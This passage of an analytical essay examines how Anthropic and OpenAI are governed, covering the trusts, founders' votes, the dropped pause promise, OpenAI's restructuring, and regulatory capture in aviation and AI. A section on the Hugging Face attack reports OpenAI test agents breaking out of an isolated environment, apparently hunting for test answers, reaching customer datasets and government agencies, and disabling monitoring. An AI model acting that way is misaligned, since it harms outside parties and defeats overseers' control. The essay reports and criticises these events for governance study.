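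Mowshowitz calls this a good-governance body, not a safety body. That criticism can be overstated, since Bernanke has run an institution that had to make unpopular decisions under pressure and Stubbs has long experience judging scientific evidence. Still, in the power-grid example, the trustees would need someone to tell them how dangerous the model was, and the people who knew the model best would be Anthropic's employees.

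For three years outsiders could not check most of this, because the trust agreement was secret. On 7 October 2026 loops called on Anthropic to publish it, and two weeks later Francis described the trust as opaque. On 26 October Anthropic filed the agreement as an exhibit to its S-1, along with the agreement that governs the founders' votes. The filing addresses the narrow complaint that the rules were secret, although it came only when the company was about to sell shares.

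Anthropic has also begun to report publicly on itself more often than Delaware law requires. In her foreword to Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), Daniela Amodei promises a new edition every year, and the trustees contribute a closing commentary. This is the kind of accountability through explanation that Mansbridge prefers. However, Anthropic itself defines what counts as success and publishes the trustees' commentary.

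### The trust's record so far

The trust was slow to use its main power. According to Zinner, it gained the right to elect four of the seven directors in February 2026. On 14 April it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. According to loops's list of board seats, his appointment gave the trust four sitting directors, about three years after Anthropic created Class T and within the four-year limit.

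The trust's majority lasted only weeks. Jay Kreps, one of its four directors, resigned in May, and the trust had still not replaced him on 7 October. For more than four months the board had three directors from the trust and three from the stockholders, with Dario Amodei entitled to break a tie. The trustees may have had good reasons to take their time, but they would probably have hurried if they had expected to need their votes soon.

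No case of the trust opposing management has become public. This could mean that the trustees settle disagreements in private or that they defer to the founders. Anthropic's decision to hold back a model does not show which, because the founders present it as their own choice.

### The founders' money and the partners' money

Each of the seven founders owns about 240 million Class A shares, according to Lichtenberg, and each has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity. At the offer price, each stake is worth nearly $20 billion, of which about $4 billion would remain after the gifts. A 1% fall in the share price, perhaps after a delayed release, would cost a founder about $200 million before the gifts or $40 million after them.

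So the pledge greatly reduces a founder's personal stake, but $4 billion is still a fortune. The pledge may not reduce the wish for a high share price by as much, because a founder who intends to fund good causes with the shares also wants them to be worth more, and can want this with a clear conscience. The trustees are less conflicted because they lose nothing if the price falls.

The founders also keep control when they give away wealth. Lichtenberg calculates that they could give away 98% of their shares and keep their say over the majority vote. Rijo found in the exhibits that two charities have granted Dario Amodei irrevocable proxies to vote their stock. Anthropic justifies the founders' control in the S-1 by calling them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Investors who accept this are trusting that the right people were chosen, and have little power to correct the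 choice afterwards. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters story, adds that Dario Amodei received nearly $18 million in 2025.

Anthropic also put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of the company and worth about $70 billion at the offer price, into a Public Benefit Fund. The fund will give to charities and may directly support people whom AI has harmed, such as workers who lost their jobs to automation. The translator might one day receive money from it. The shares carry no vote, so the fund gives the people it compensates no say in the decisions that harmed them.

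According to Zinner's account of the prospectus, Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic's stock after the listing and Google owned 13.4%. Neither can vote those shares on general matters. But Anthropic needs its partners for computing power as well as capital. It has committed about $900 billion over many years, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, and $70.7 billion of that falls due in the 12 months after September 2026. Five of the seven companies that bought stock in the private sale also supply it with chips or computing capacity, directly or through others. One of them, Broadcom, has agreed to lend up to $42 billion towards the rent on its chips. The interest rate is 9%, or 13% during what the contract calls a breach period.

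Some of the partners' funding depends on Anthropic's sales. Rijo reports that Google can tie funding to revenue targets, but the targets are blacked out in the published contract, so outsiders can't tell how long a delay would put that money at risk. Zinner cautions that having such rights doesn't mean any supplier has used them to apply pressure. The listing has also made Anthropic less dependent on its suppliers' funding. Google paid $10 billion in the private sale, which halved the conditional financing it still had to provide. A company that has just raised $117 billion can afford to lose $1.7 billion on a safer model, though its contracts would matter more if a pause lasted a year.

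### The promise to pause

Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models became too powerful for the safeguards it had ready. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* quotes the company's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, as saying that it "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" in that case. A long-standing critic of the company says employees told him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy "binds them to a mast", a reference to Ulysses, whose crew tied him up so that he could hear the sirens without steering towards them.

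In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. On 18 November, the day Anthropic priced its shares, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, released a statement calling the company "not a safe AI company". *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that the statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February decision. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. *AISN #86* (Center for AI Safety, 2026) reported more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

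Anthropic answers that slowing down works only if the whole industry does it. Mowshowitz takes this from the S-1, in which the company accepts outside evaluators working on its premises but will not slow frontier development on its own. The argument has some force, because if a competitor would release a similar model a month later, a pause by Anthropic gives the public one more month and may leave a less careful developer in the lead. Still, the founders' letter keeps open the option of slowing down even if Anthropic loses ground to competitors.

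But every developer can make this argument, and it sounds most convincing when the race is closest. A promise made in 2023 was useful because it would still apply in 2026, when stopping had become much more expensive. If restraint is optional, it depends on what the founders and directors think at the time, and Delaware law had already allowed them to choose it.

In principle, the trust could serve the purpose of the old promise, since trustees without shares should find it easier than founders to recommend stopping. But stopping would be a far greater sacrifice than the three-month delay. Mowshowitz interprets the S-1 to mean that Anthropic's central business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if this plan fails. The trust and the founders' votes protect the company from impatient stockholders, but they do not slow down OpenAI or Google. A trustee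 who thought the race too dangerous would have to persuade the board to give up Anthropic's place in it. If Mowshowitz is right, the founders and employees could then together overrule the trust.

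## OpenAI and the charity that controls it

Anthropic's trust has no named beneficiaries, whereas OpenAI declared in its 2018 Charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." OpenAI promised to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits everyone, and defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It also promised that if another careful project with similar values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it.

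A company's announcement that it has a duty to humanity does not normally bind it legally. OpenAI's claim had some legal substance because it began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit, whose directors have to serve its charitable purpose. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money for computing power, but the nonprofit stayed in charge and capped what investors could earn. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* said that the nonprofit "can override any for-profit interests" and could cancel the company's obligations to its shareholders.

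### Five days in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors on the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Investors had no vote. Five days later, Altman was set to return, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board.

Microsoft and OpenAI's staff had no formal say in the board's decision to dismiss Altman, but together they defeated it. Microsoft, which had promised OpenAI about $13 billion and supplied its computing power, offered to hire Altman and any staff who followed him. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Many of them had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at around $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. They also had a reason besides money to revolt, since the directors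 had barely explained their decision, even to the staff. If the directors had held out, the people who knew how to build the models would probably have gone on building them at Microsoft, which had no charitable mission.

### The bargain with two attorneys general

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control. The nonprofit would have become a minority shareholder that gave money to health care, education and science. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, pressed for changes, and in 2025 OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control. It completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit is now called the OpenAI Foundation, and the business is a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group.

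The table draws on the *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had campaigned against the restructuring. The statement compares the old structure, the proposal and the result.

| | 2019 to 2025 | Proposal of December 2024 | Result in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| What the nonprofit controls | Management of the company | Nothing beyond a minority shareholder's vote | Safety and security decisions, and appointments to the company's board |
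| Attorneys general can oversee the company through charity law | Yes | No | Only through the nonprofit's powers and OpenAI's written promises |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the investors' caps | Reportedly about $30 billion | 26%, worth about $130 billion, plus a right to more shares |

Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, through a special class of stock. (OpenAI calls this stock Class N, the name Anthropic uses for shares that have almost no votes.) The Foundation can also remove directors, and so can the shareholders by a two-thirds vote, but shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If the Foundation held 26% of the shares and voted them against a removal, about 90% of the other shares would have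 to support the removal for it to pass. The required support will fall if the company issues new shares that reduce the Foundation's percentage.

On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, whereas in other decisions they balance it against stockholders' financial interests. In the earlier example of a model that would earn its developer $1 billion and do $10 billion of expected harm, OpenAI's directors would have to ignore the $1 billion. They could still vote for release if they believed the model would do humanity more than $10 billion of good. An outsider would find it hard to tell whether they sincerely believed this or just found it convenient.

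The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order extra precautions or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee can give these orders itself, whereas Anthropic's trustees would have to work through Anthropic's board. The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings and receives its papers. The first chair is Zico Kolter, a machine-learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University.

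The attorneys general also obtained several promises that make the arrangement easier to supervise:

- The company will publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year.
- Its senior staff will be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter.
- The Foundation will give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or a new mission.
- Within a year, a second Foundation director, besides the committee's chair, will stay off the company's board.

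OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* calls the result "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today". The committee's power to halt a release supports that claim. But outsiders cannot tell exactly how far the power extends, because OpenAI has not published the 2024 resolution that defines it or the contract that binds the company to respect it. *Not For Private Gain* also criticizes the mission-only rule for not expressly covering other decisions in which profit and mission conflict, such as lobbying.

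The Charter's promise to stop competing with and help a competitor survives in a weaker form. The company must publish the Charter and use its principles, but its certificate of incorporation leaves out the promise. Including it there would have made it legally binding. In April 2026 OpenAI issued new principles. Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* found that they offer suggestions to the whole industry, whereas the Charter made commitments for OpenAI itself.

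OpenAI has also dropped the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filings (Fortune, 2026). Alnoor Ebrahim, the Tufts professor who objected that the board reports on its own results, told Fortune that the change will make it hard to hold the two boards accountable for safety. The mission-only rule partly addresses his concern, because it applies to safety decisions however OpenAI words the mission. But directors who may consider only the mission are freer to favour early release if the mission doesn't mention safety.

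It is doubtful that the Foundation could now dismiss Altman successfully, although it still has the legal power to remove him from the company's board. The restructuring abolished the old caps on profit and gave the company what Altman, in a letter to staff quoted in The Flaw's *Fiduciary Duties, Public Benefit, and Profits*, called "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock". Employees therefore have at least as much reason as in 2023 to resist anything that threatens the share price. Halting one model would be a much smaller sacrifice for them than losing their chief executive.

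### The Foundation's own stake

Unlike Anthropic's trustees, the OpenAI Foundation has a lot to lose when the share price falls. Its holding was worth close to $200 billion by September 2026, according to a first-year audit by Not For Private Gain (2026). A 1% fall, perhaps after a delayed release, would cost it about $2 billion. In March 2026 the foundation said it planned to spend at least half that amount, $1 billion, over the following year. Directors who want to spend the money on medical research have a respectable reason to want the price to rise, as Anthropic's founders do.

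The Foundation also holds a warrant that entitles it to additional shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which requires average growth of about 16.6% a year. At 17%, the price would reach the target after roughly 14 years and 8 months, so a one-year pause with no growth would forfeit the warrant. At 20%, it would take under 13 years, so the price would still reach the target in time after the same pause. Not For Private Gain warned in 2025 that the warrant might bias the committee towards speed. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the warrant covers, so outsiders can't judge how strong the bias might be.

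Some directors also have personal interests in companies that do business with OpenAI. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the agreement's first year, reports that Altman holds stakes worth more than $2 billion in about nine such companies. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, an OpenAI business partner. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. None of this proves that anyone has made a bad decision. A majority of the company's directors must be independent, but the memorandum lets the company's own board decide which outside relationships compromise a director's judgement.

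### Two delays and two separate directors

The best available evidence that the committee uses its powers is Kolter's testimony in May 2026 in *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit over OpenAI's change of structure. He said that the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model, that its requests for information had caused delays on many other occasions, and that the company had not pushed back. His testimony doesn't show how long the delays lasted or how much they set back OpenAI's business. A company that readily waits a week for more data may still resist a delay when a competitor is about to launch.

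When OpenAI restructured, Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* described the Foundation's directors at the time as people who largely deferred to Altman. A director on both boards owes a duty to the mission on the Foundation's board and, except in safety matters, must weigh stockholders' returns on the company's board. The agreed remedy is a yearly training session on these duties from outside lawyers and the company's own chief compliance officer.

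On 9 September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a former Anthropic trustee, to its board. It said he would join the Safety and Security Committee and attend the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. The Foundation had to appoint a second director who was not on the company's board, and it did so seven weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card* calls the appointment the bare minimum and suggests that it was for publicity, since OpenAI was then under heavy criticism over safety. That may be true, but Christiano also knows the subject far better than most directors would. The larger weakness is that nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still sit on both boards. The Foundation also keeps control only while it holds its special stock, which its board can give up after notifying the attorneys general.

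The committee's members serve part-time. In September Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help it oversee the company, although it had hired people to make grants. The Foundation also had no chief executive. Taylor testified at the same trial that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization", although it can halt the company's models.

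The memorandum entitles the Foundation to the company's staff, research and models free of charge, as far as its mission reasonably requires them. If the Foundation and the company disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. So if the committee lacks staff, the board can demand them from the company, though most of the board's members also direct that company.

### The attack on Hugging Face

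In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack in an environment it intended to be isolated. About 700 AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little human direction, took part over roughly two and a half days. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports Hugging Face's finding that the agents were apparently looking for the answers to the test. They gained access to five customer datasets.

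OpenAI staff had earlier opportunities to stop the tests. According to Not For Private Gain's audit, which draws on OpenAI's technical report, responders linked suspicious activity to the tests on 27 June but advised that stopping them "was not required". After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, OpenAI fixed it and resumed testing three days later. The systems it used to monitor models' reasoning were not running on these tests. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible for the attack, and by then Hugging Face had publicly disclosed it.

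These were decisions about safety and security, so the company had to make them with only the mission in mind. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the warning signs. Its authority covers developing models as well as releasing them, so it could have ordered a halt. But a part-time committee can't stop a test if it doesn't know the test has gone wrong. Its power to block a release is also of limited use when the harm happens before anyone has proposed one.

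OpenAI published its technical report in August and said that the committee would oversee its investigation. It also paused some work on its next model, Astra, tightened its test environments and added monitoring. More incidents then came to light. *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that OpenAI's models had accessed four Australian agencies in June. Anthropic's and Meta's models also entered outside organisations' systems during tests, though Not For Private Gain considers the Hugging Face attack arguably the most serious of these incidents. Control by a charity did not prevent this kind of accident at OpenAI, and it also happened at companies that no charity controls.

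In the same audit, the coalition assessed 20 commitments OpenAI had made to the attorneys general. It rated OpenAI compliant on five and "presumed compliant" on eight more. It rated three potentially noncompliant: the mission-only rule, the Foundation's resources and the independence of the company's directors. The other four were partly met, uncertain or not yet due. The coalition had opposed the restructuring and had good reason to publicise a clear breach, so the fact that it identified none counts in OpenAI's favour. But it presumed compliance on matters such as the committee's contractual approval right because so little about them is public.

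The annual mission report could fill some of these gaps. OpenAI had not published one when the audit came out in September, and according to the coalition the first was due in late October. The coalition wants the report to explain when the committee has used its powers and what OpenAI told the committee before the attack. The memorandum requires only that the report show progress towards the mission, so OpenAI could devote most of it to the Foundation's grants.

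### Who can enforce a charity's purpose

A charity's beneficiaries are usually too numerous or too vaguely defined to sue, so American states have their attorneys general act for them. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries under Delaware law, and OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity". The attorney general therefore represents people everywhere, including a translator in Lisbon who loses work to a chatbot, but is elected only by the voters of Delaware, a state of about a million people.

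The translator has no vote there, and an attorney general has local interests to look after. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists a promise that OpenAI "will remain right here in California" among the concessions that the state's attorney general won. The memorandum's opening pages discuss jobs and tax revenue at length, and its first promise is about where OpenAI will have its headquarters. Keeping OpenAI in the state may benefit Californians, but it does nothing for most of humanity. The jobs and tax revenue also give the state a reason not to press OpenAI too hard.

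The attorneys general have advantages too. They own no shares in OpenAI and can go to court. The memorandum stays in force after Bonta leaves office unless both sides agree in writing to end it. When the Foundation proposes a change of control or mission, California can hire experts to review it at the Foundation's expense. Jennings hired independent lawyers and the investment bank Moelis for her review of the restructuring. The attorneys general can also challenge the Foundation's directors if, for example, the committee allows the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons.

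Private enforcement has been less successful. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it money in its early years, sued in 2024, alleging among other things that Altman and others had breached a charitable trust. *Musk v. Altman* went to trial in 2026 but failed because Musk had sued too late, so the jury never reached the alleged breach. Musk also owned a competing AI developer, so he was not an ideal representative of the public. Time limits protect defendants from very old complaints, but they can run out long before a decision made today harms anyone born in 2090. Outsiders did learn more about the committee from Kolter's and Taylor's testimony at the trial than from what OpenAI had published in the months since the restructuring.

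### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 California Attorney General Bonta sued both the Foundation and the company in San Francisco Superior Court over the Hugging Face attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two general laws. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards. Public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a community shares, and he argues that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone with a computer connected to the internet. Neither claim depends on OpenAI's charitable purpose, so California could bring both against a developer that no charity controls.

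Bonta may have had practical reasons for this choice. To prove a breach of charitable duty, he would need to show what the directors knew and why they acted as they did, and OpenAI holds most of the relevant records. The complaint accuses OpenAI of stonewalling his investigation by answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and some redacted messages. It also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and, according to Xinhua, contrasts this with the 27 incidents OpenAI had disclosed publicly. The memorandum had promised Bonta's office "timely information" about OpenAI's operations, but within a year the office was using subpoenas to get it.

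OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that the suit appears to single out OpenAI for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and said that it would continue to work constructively with Bonta's office. On the day of the suit, OpenAI also announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it was letting outside assessors examine its models and safeguards.

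Boone reports that the suit cites OpenAI's own findings, including its disclosure that agents inside the company had been able to disable monitoring. Companies that expect lawsuits to cite what they disclose have a reason to publish less. But the gap between 80 incidents and 27 suggests that voluntary disclosure was already incomplete.

Bonta is asking for penalties of up to $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two defendants, one per incident, the penalties would total at most $400,000, a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size. If it counted one violation for each person who saw a misleading statement, a million people would bring the maximum to $5 billion. Bonta also wants the court to order OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he alleges were unlawful, end those practices, and remove the danger to the public.

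The case is weeks old, and no court has tested the allegations. If Bonta wins the order, a judge will be able to require safer testing at OpenAI, which the Foundation's committee has had the authority to do all along.

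## Regulators influenced by the firms they regulate: aviation and AI

California sued OpenAI four months after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. A regulator can act earlier if companies need its approval before they sell a product, as they already do for aircraft and medicines. Unlike the OpenAI Foundation, a regulator owns no shares in the companies it oversees. But officials depend on those companies for technical information and sometimes for their next job, and the politicians above them depend on companies for campaign money. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry steers its own regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's interests.

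### How a few firms outweigh the public

The classic account is the economist George Stigler's. *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. One of his examples was the American limit on oil imports, which by his figures cost consumers $5 billion a year in higher prices, or about $25 for each of roughly 200 million Americans. The limit was worth as much to the industry as $2.5 billion a year in cash. If a hundred firms had shared that equally, each would have gained $25 million a year.

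A firm with $25 million at stake will pay lobbyists and follow every hearing. A consumer would waste a day by studying import quotas to save $25, since one vote would hardly change the outcome. Politicians therefore hear mostly from the firms. Stigler pointed out that a political party needs votes and resources, and that an organised industry can supply both. A politician who refuses favours to ten large industries gives each of them a reason to fund an opponent, while the voters who avoided a small cost barely notice.

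Firms often want the state to protect them from competition. Stigler expected industries to prefer limits on entry to subsidies, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who take a share of it. When he wrote, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not allowed a new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. Industries also ask for rules that hurt substitutes. In the early 1930s Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains.

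People not yet born are the extreme case of an unorganised group. Consumers might campaign against import quotas if the cost to each of them rose from $25 to $2,500, but people who will be born in 2090 can't campaign now, however large their losses will be. They also have no votes or money to offer a party. On Stigler's theory, a politician will take up their cause only if living voters or donors care about it.

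Stigler's evidence was weaker than his conclusion. He found that states allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned more of them, where railways made longer hauls and so feared trucks less, and where the roads were better. That fits the theory, though good roads are also a sensible public reason to allow heavy trucks. When he tested whether larger and more urban occupations obtained licensing laws earlier, over half of his estimates were not statistically significant. A fifty-year reassessment in ProMarket puts overclaiming first among the paper's five core weaknesses. (The centre that publishes ProMarket is named after Stigler.)

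### What it takes to prove capture

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that commentators diagnose capture whenever a regulator disappoints them. They ask anyone who makes the charge to show three things:

1. What the public interest was, stated clearly enough that somebody could prove the account wrong.
2. That policy shifted away from it and towards the industry's interest.
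3. That the industry deliberately pushed for the shift, and pushed effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

An industry's benefit from a rule does not prove that the industry captured its regulator, because the benefit could be a coincidence, a mistake or a side effect of a rule that also serves the public. Carpenter and Moss compare such evidence to an argument between a father and son a few days before somebody murders the father, which makes the son a suspect but is not enough to convict him. In 1892, the lawyer Richard Olney wrote to assure a railway president that the new Interstate Commerce Commission could be "of great use to the railroads". Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof that the railways captured the commission, but Carpenter and Moss are equally unconvinced by it, because Olney was only predicting what the commission would do.

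Moss and Carpenter also distinguish weak capture from strong capture. Suppose a safety rule would bring the public a net benefit of $10 billion, and lobbying reduces this to $4 billion. The capture is weak, because the public would still lose $4 billion if the rule were abolished. Capture is strong only if lobbying turns the rule into a net loss, so that the public would be better off with no rule or a completely new one. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is far less common, which matters because people who allege capture often recommend deregulation.

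The hardest part is defining the public interest. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests using the purposes that Congress has written into law. Courts and researchers can check an agency's conduct against those purposes, but this test misses failures towards people the law leaves out. For example, if Congress told an agency to protect only present consumers, officials could ignore everyone born later and still pass the test.

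### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify that a new aircraft design is safe before American airlines can fly it. Congress has long let the agency delegate this work, and Boeing engineers did much of the checking of the 737 MAX on the FAA's behalf. Boeing selected these engineers and paid their salaries. A few dozen FAA staff oversaw about 1,500 Boeing employees in the delegation programme.

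The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. Boeing added software, called MCAS, that pushed the nose down when a sensor showed it pointing too high. In October 2018 and March 2019 a faulty sensor reading set off the software, and the pilots could not regain control. The two crashes killed 346 people, as WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures* reports.

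The main congressional account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). According to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*, the investigators found that Boeing withheld crucial information from the FAA, Boeing's customers and pilots, and concealed the existence of MCAS from pilots. Democratic staff wrote the report, and the committee's Republicans called it "partisan".

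In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when the 737 MAX's MCAS software activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing had assumed in its safety analysis that pilots would respond within about four seconds. Several of the Boeing engineers who were supposed to act for the FAA under its delegation system knew about the test and did not tell the agency. Boeing also had a commercial reason to play down the software, because it had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off the price of each plane if the FAA required pilots to train for the MAX in a simulator.

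The case meets much of Carpenter and Moss's test. Nobody disputes that aircraft should be safe, and the law requires the FAA to ensure this. The FAA clearly departed from that goal when it approved a plane with a dangerous and poorly understood system, and Boeing deliberately withheld information that might have prevented the approval.

Yet a company has little need to hide things from a regulator it controls. Boeing's secrecy suggests it expected the FAA to object, or at least demand more training, if the agency's engineers understood the software. An alternative explanation to regulatory capture is that the FAA lacked the staff and knowledge to check Boeing's work, and Boeing took advantage. The remedy depends on which explanation is right, since hiring more engineers would help an agency that doesn't understand a design but not one whose managers prefer to please the manufacturer.

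The dispute over the MAX's rudder cables looks more like capture, though the cables played no part in the crashes. The FAA had the necessary expertise in that case but did not use it. Its specialists wanted better protection for the cables in case an engine broke apart, and managers overruled them after Boeing objected.

Boeing and other manufacturers had also lobbied Congress for more delegation, and they got it in a law passed in October 2018, the month of the first crash. The law came too late to affect the MAX's approval, but it exposes a weakness in Carpenter's benchmark. When an industry helps write a statute, an agency that faithfully carries it out will not look captured.

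Congress reversed course with a law passed in December 2020. The FAA must now approve the individual employees who act for it, and may not delegate certification of a new safety-critical feature until it has reviewed the manufacturer's assumptions, including how pilots will react. Manufacturers must disclose more about such features, and supervisors who put improper pressure on the delegated engineers face penalties. These rules address both the conflict of interest and the FAA's lack of knowledge. But the law kept delegation, and manufacturers still pay the engineers. In February 2024, an expert panel created by the law reported that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation against these engineers, but that some remained, particularly in decisions about pay.

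### What AI companies do to influence policy

An AI regulator would start with a larger gap in knowledge than the FAA, which has certified aircraft for decades. In a brief for the Canadian research institute Mila, von Knebel warns that regulators struggle to recruit specialists because companies pay more, and may end up relying on the companies to tell them what is dangerous.

In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues asked policy experts how the industry was using such advantages. They held 17 interviews, one of them with a group, in January and February 2024. None of the interviewees worked for a developer of general-purpose models at the time. The table shows the number of interviews in which experts identified each channel as important.

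| Channel of influence | What it can involve | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Framing regulation as a way to lose a race with China | 15 |
| Advocacy | Private meetings, dinners and lobbying by trade associations | 13 |
| Academic capture | Funding laboratories and supplying their computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding details of training data | 9 |
| Status | Officials deferring to famous executives and engineers | 7 |
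| Media capture | Sponsored articles and jointly hosted events | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Campaign money or flattering invitations to speak | 4 |
| Information overload | Sending officials more material than they can assess | 1 |

Most interviewees worried that the industry would obtain weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors. One of them said that regulatory barriers to entry mean little "when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs". Another thought developers had no reason to seek such barriers because they had not yet turned their products into successful businesses. A company like Anthropic has since done so, so the motive may be stronger than when Wei and colleagues conducted the interviews.

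Most interviewees did not think the industry had already captured American AI policy. Interviewees also disagreed about what that policy should achieve, naming 14 different goals. Harm prevention came up in 15 interviews, and no other goal came up in more than seven. Without some agreement on the public interest, it is hard to show that a policy has moved away from it. The sample was small and not random, and the counts measure what experts noticed, which may differ from what worked, because an outsider could easily miss a private meeting that changed a senator's mind.

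Wei and colleagues recommend that governments build up their own technical staff and that academics and auditors have funding independent of the industry. Most of the experts doubted that disclosure rules would be enough. One thought making legislators reveal their meetings with lobbyists would help only slightly.

### What companies put in writing

Public comments are easier to observe than private meetings between firms and regulators. American agencies must normally invite and consider comments on a proposed rule, and they often seek comments before drafting one. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected 13,698 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They removed short comments, duplicates and unreadable files, which left 2,664. They then used a language model to extract the sources cited in these comments and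 compared types of commenter.

The citations in their comments suggest that companies were not overwhelming agencies with technical evidence. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, while a civil society or university comment of the same length cited nine or ten. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Trade associations, which often speak for the same businesses, cited more than three times as many legal sources as businesses did, so companies may leave the legal argument to their associations.

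Businesses did not stand out for citing themselves either. About half of their comments did so, a share not reliably different from that of other groups. Of the 779 commenters, 38 accounted for 55% of all self-citations, and those 38 included 13 civil society organisations and 10 businesses. But 64% of businesses' self-citations were to preprints, papers that had not yet passed peer review, compared with 38.5% for universities.

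Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that comments alone let companies capture regulators through information. The word "alone" matters because a company that can meet officials privately has less need to persuade them with sources cited in comments. Business comments mostly cited websites, and the study did not establish what was on them. An AI company's technical report on its own site could count as a website, so some of the gap may reflect differences in format.

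The study also could not measure whether any comment changed a rule. It cites Alexander Love's analysis of 854 federal rules, which found that when agencies referred to comments, they left the binding text unchanged about two-thirds of the time.

Tran and colleagues excluded from their analysis 10,452 comments shorter than two pages, at least 8,327 of them written by individuals. This was reasonable for a study of evidence, because such short comments rarely contain any. But the number of short comments from individuals also fits Stigler's account of who finds it worthwhile to become informed. Thousands of people cared enough about AI to write to their government, but most did not have the time or staff to write something an agency could use.

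### Weaker rules in California

California's AI legislation is one test of the claim that the industry weakens rules. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to shut them down and to hire outside auditors. A year later he signed a narrower law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers.

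The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. A developer can rewrite its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons. The law was already in force in February 2026, but it did not prevent Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause that month.

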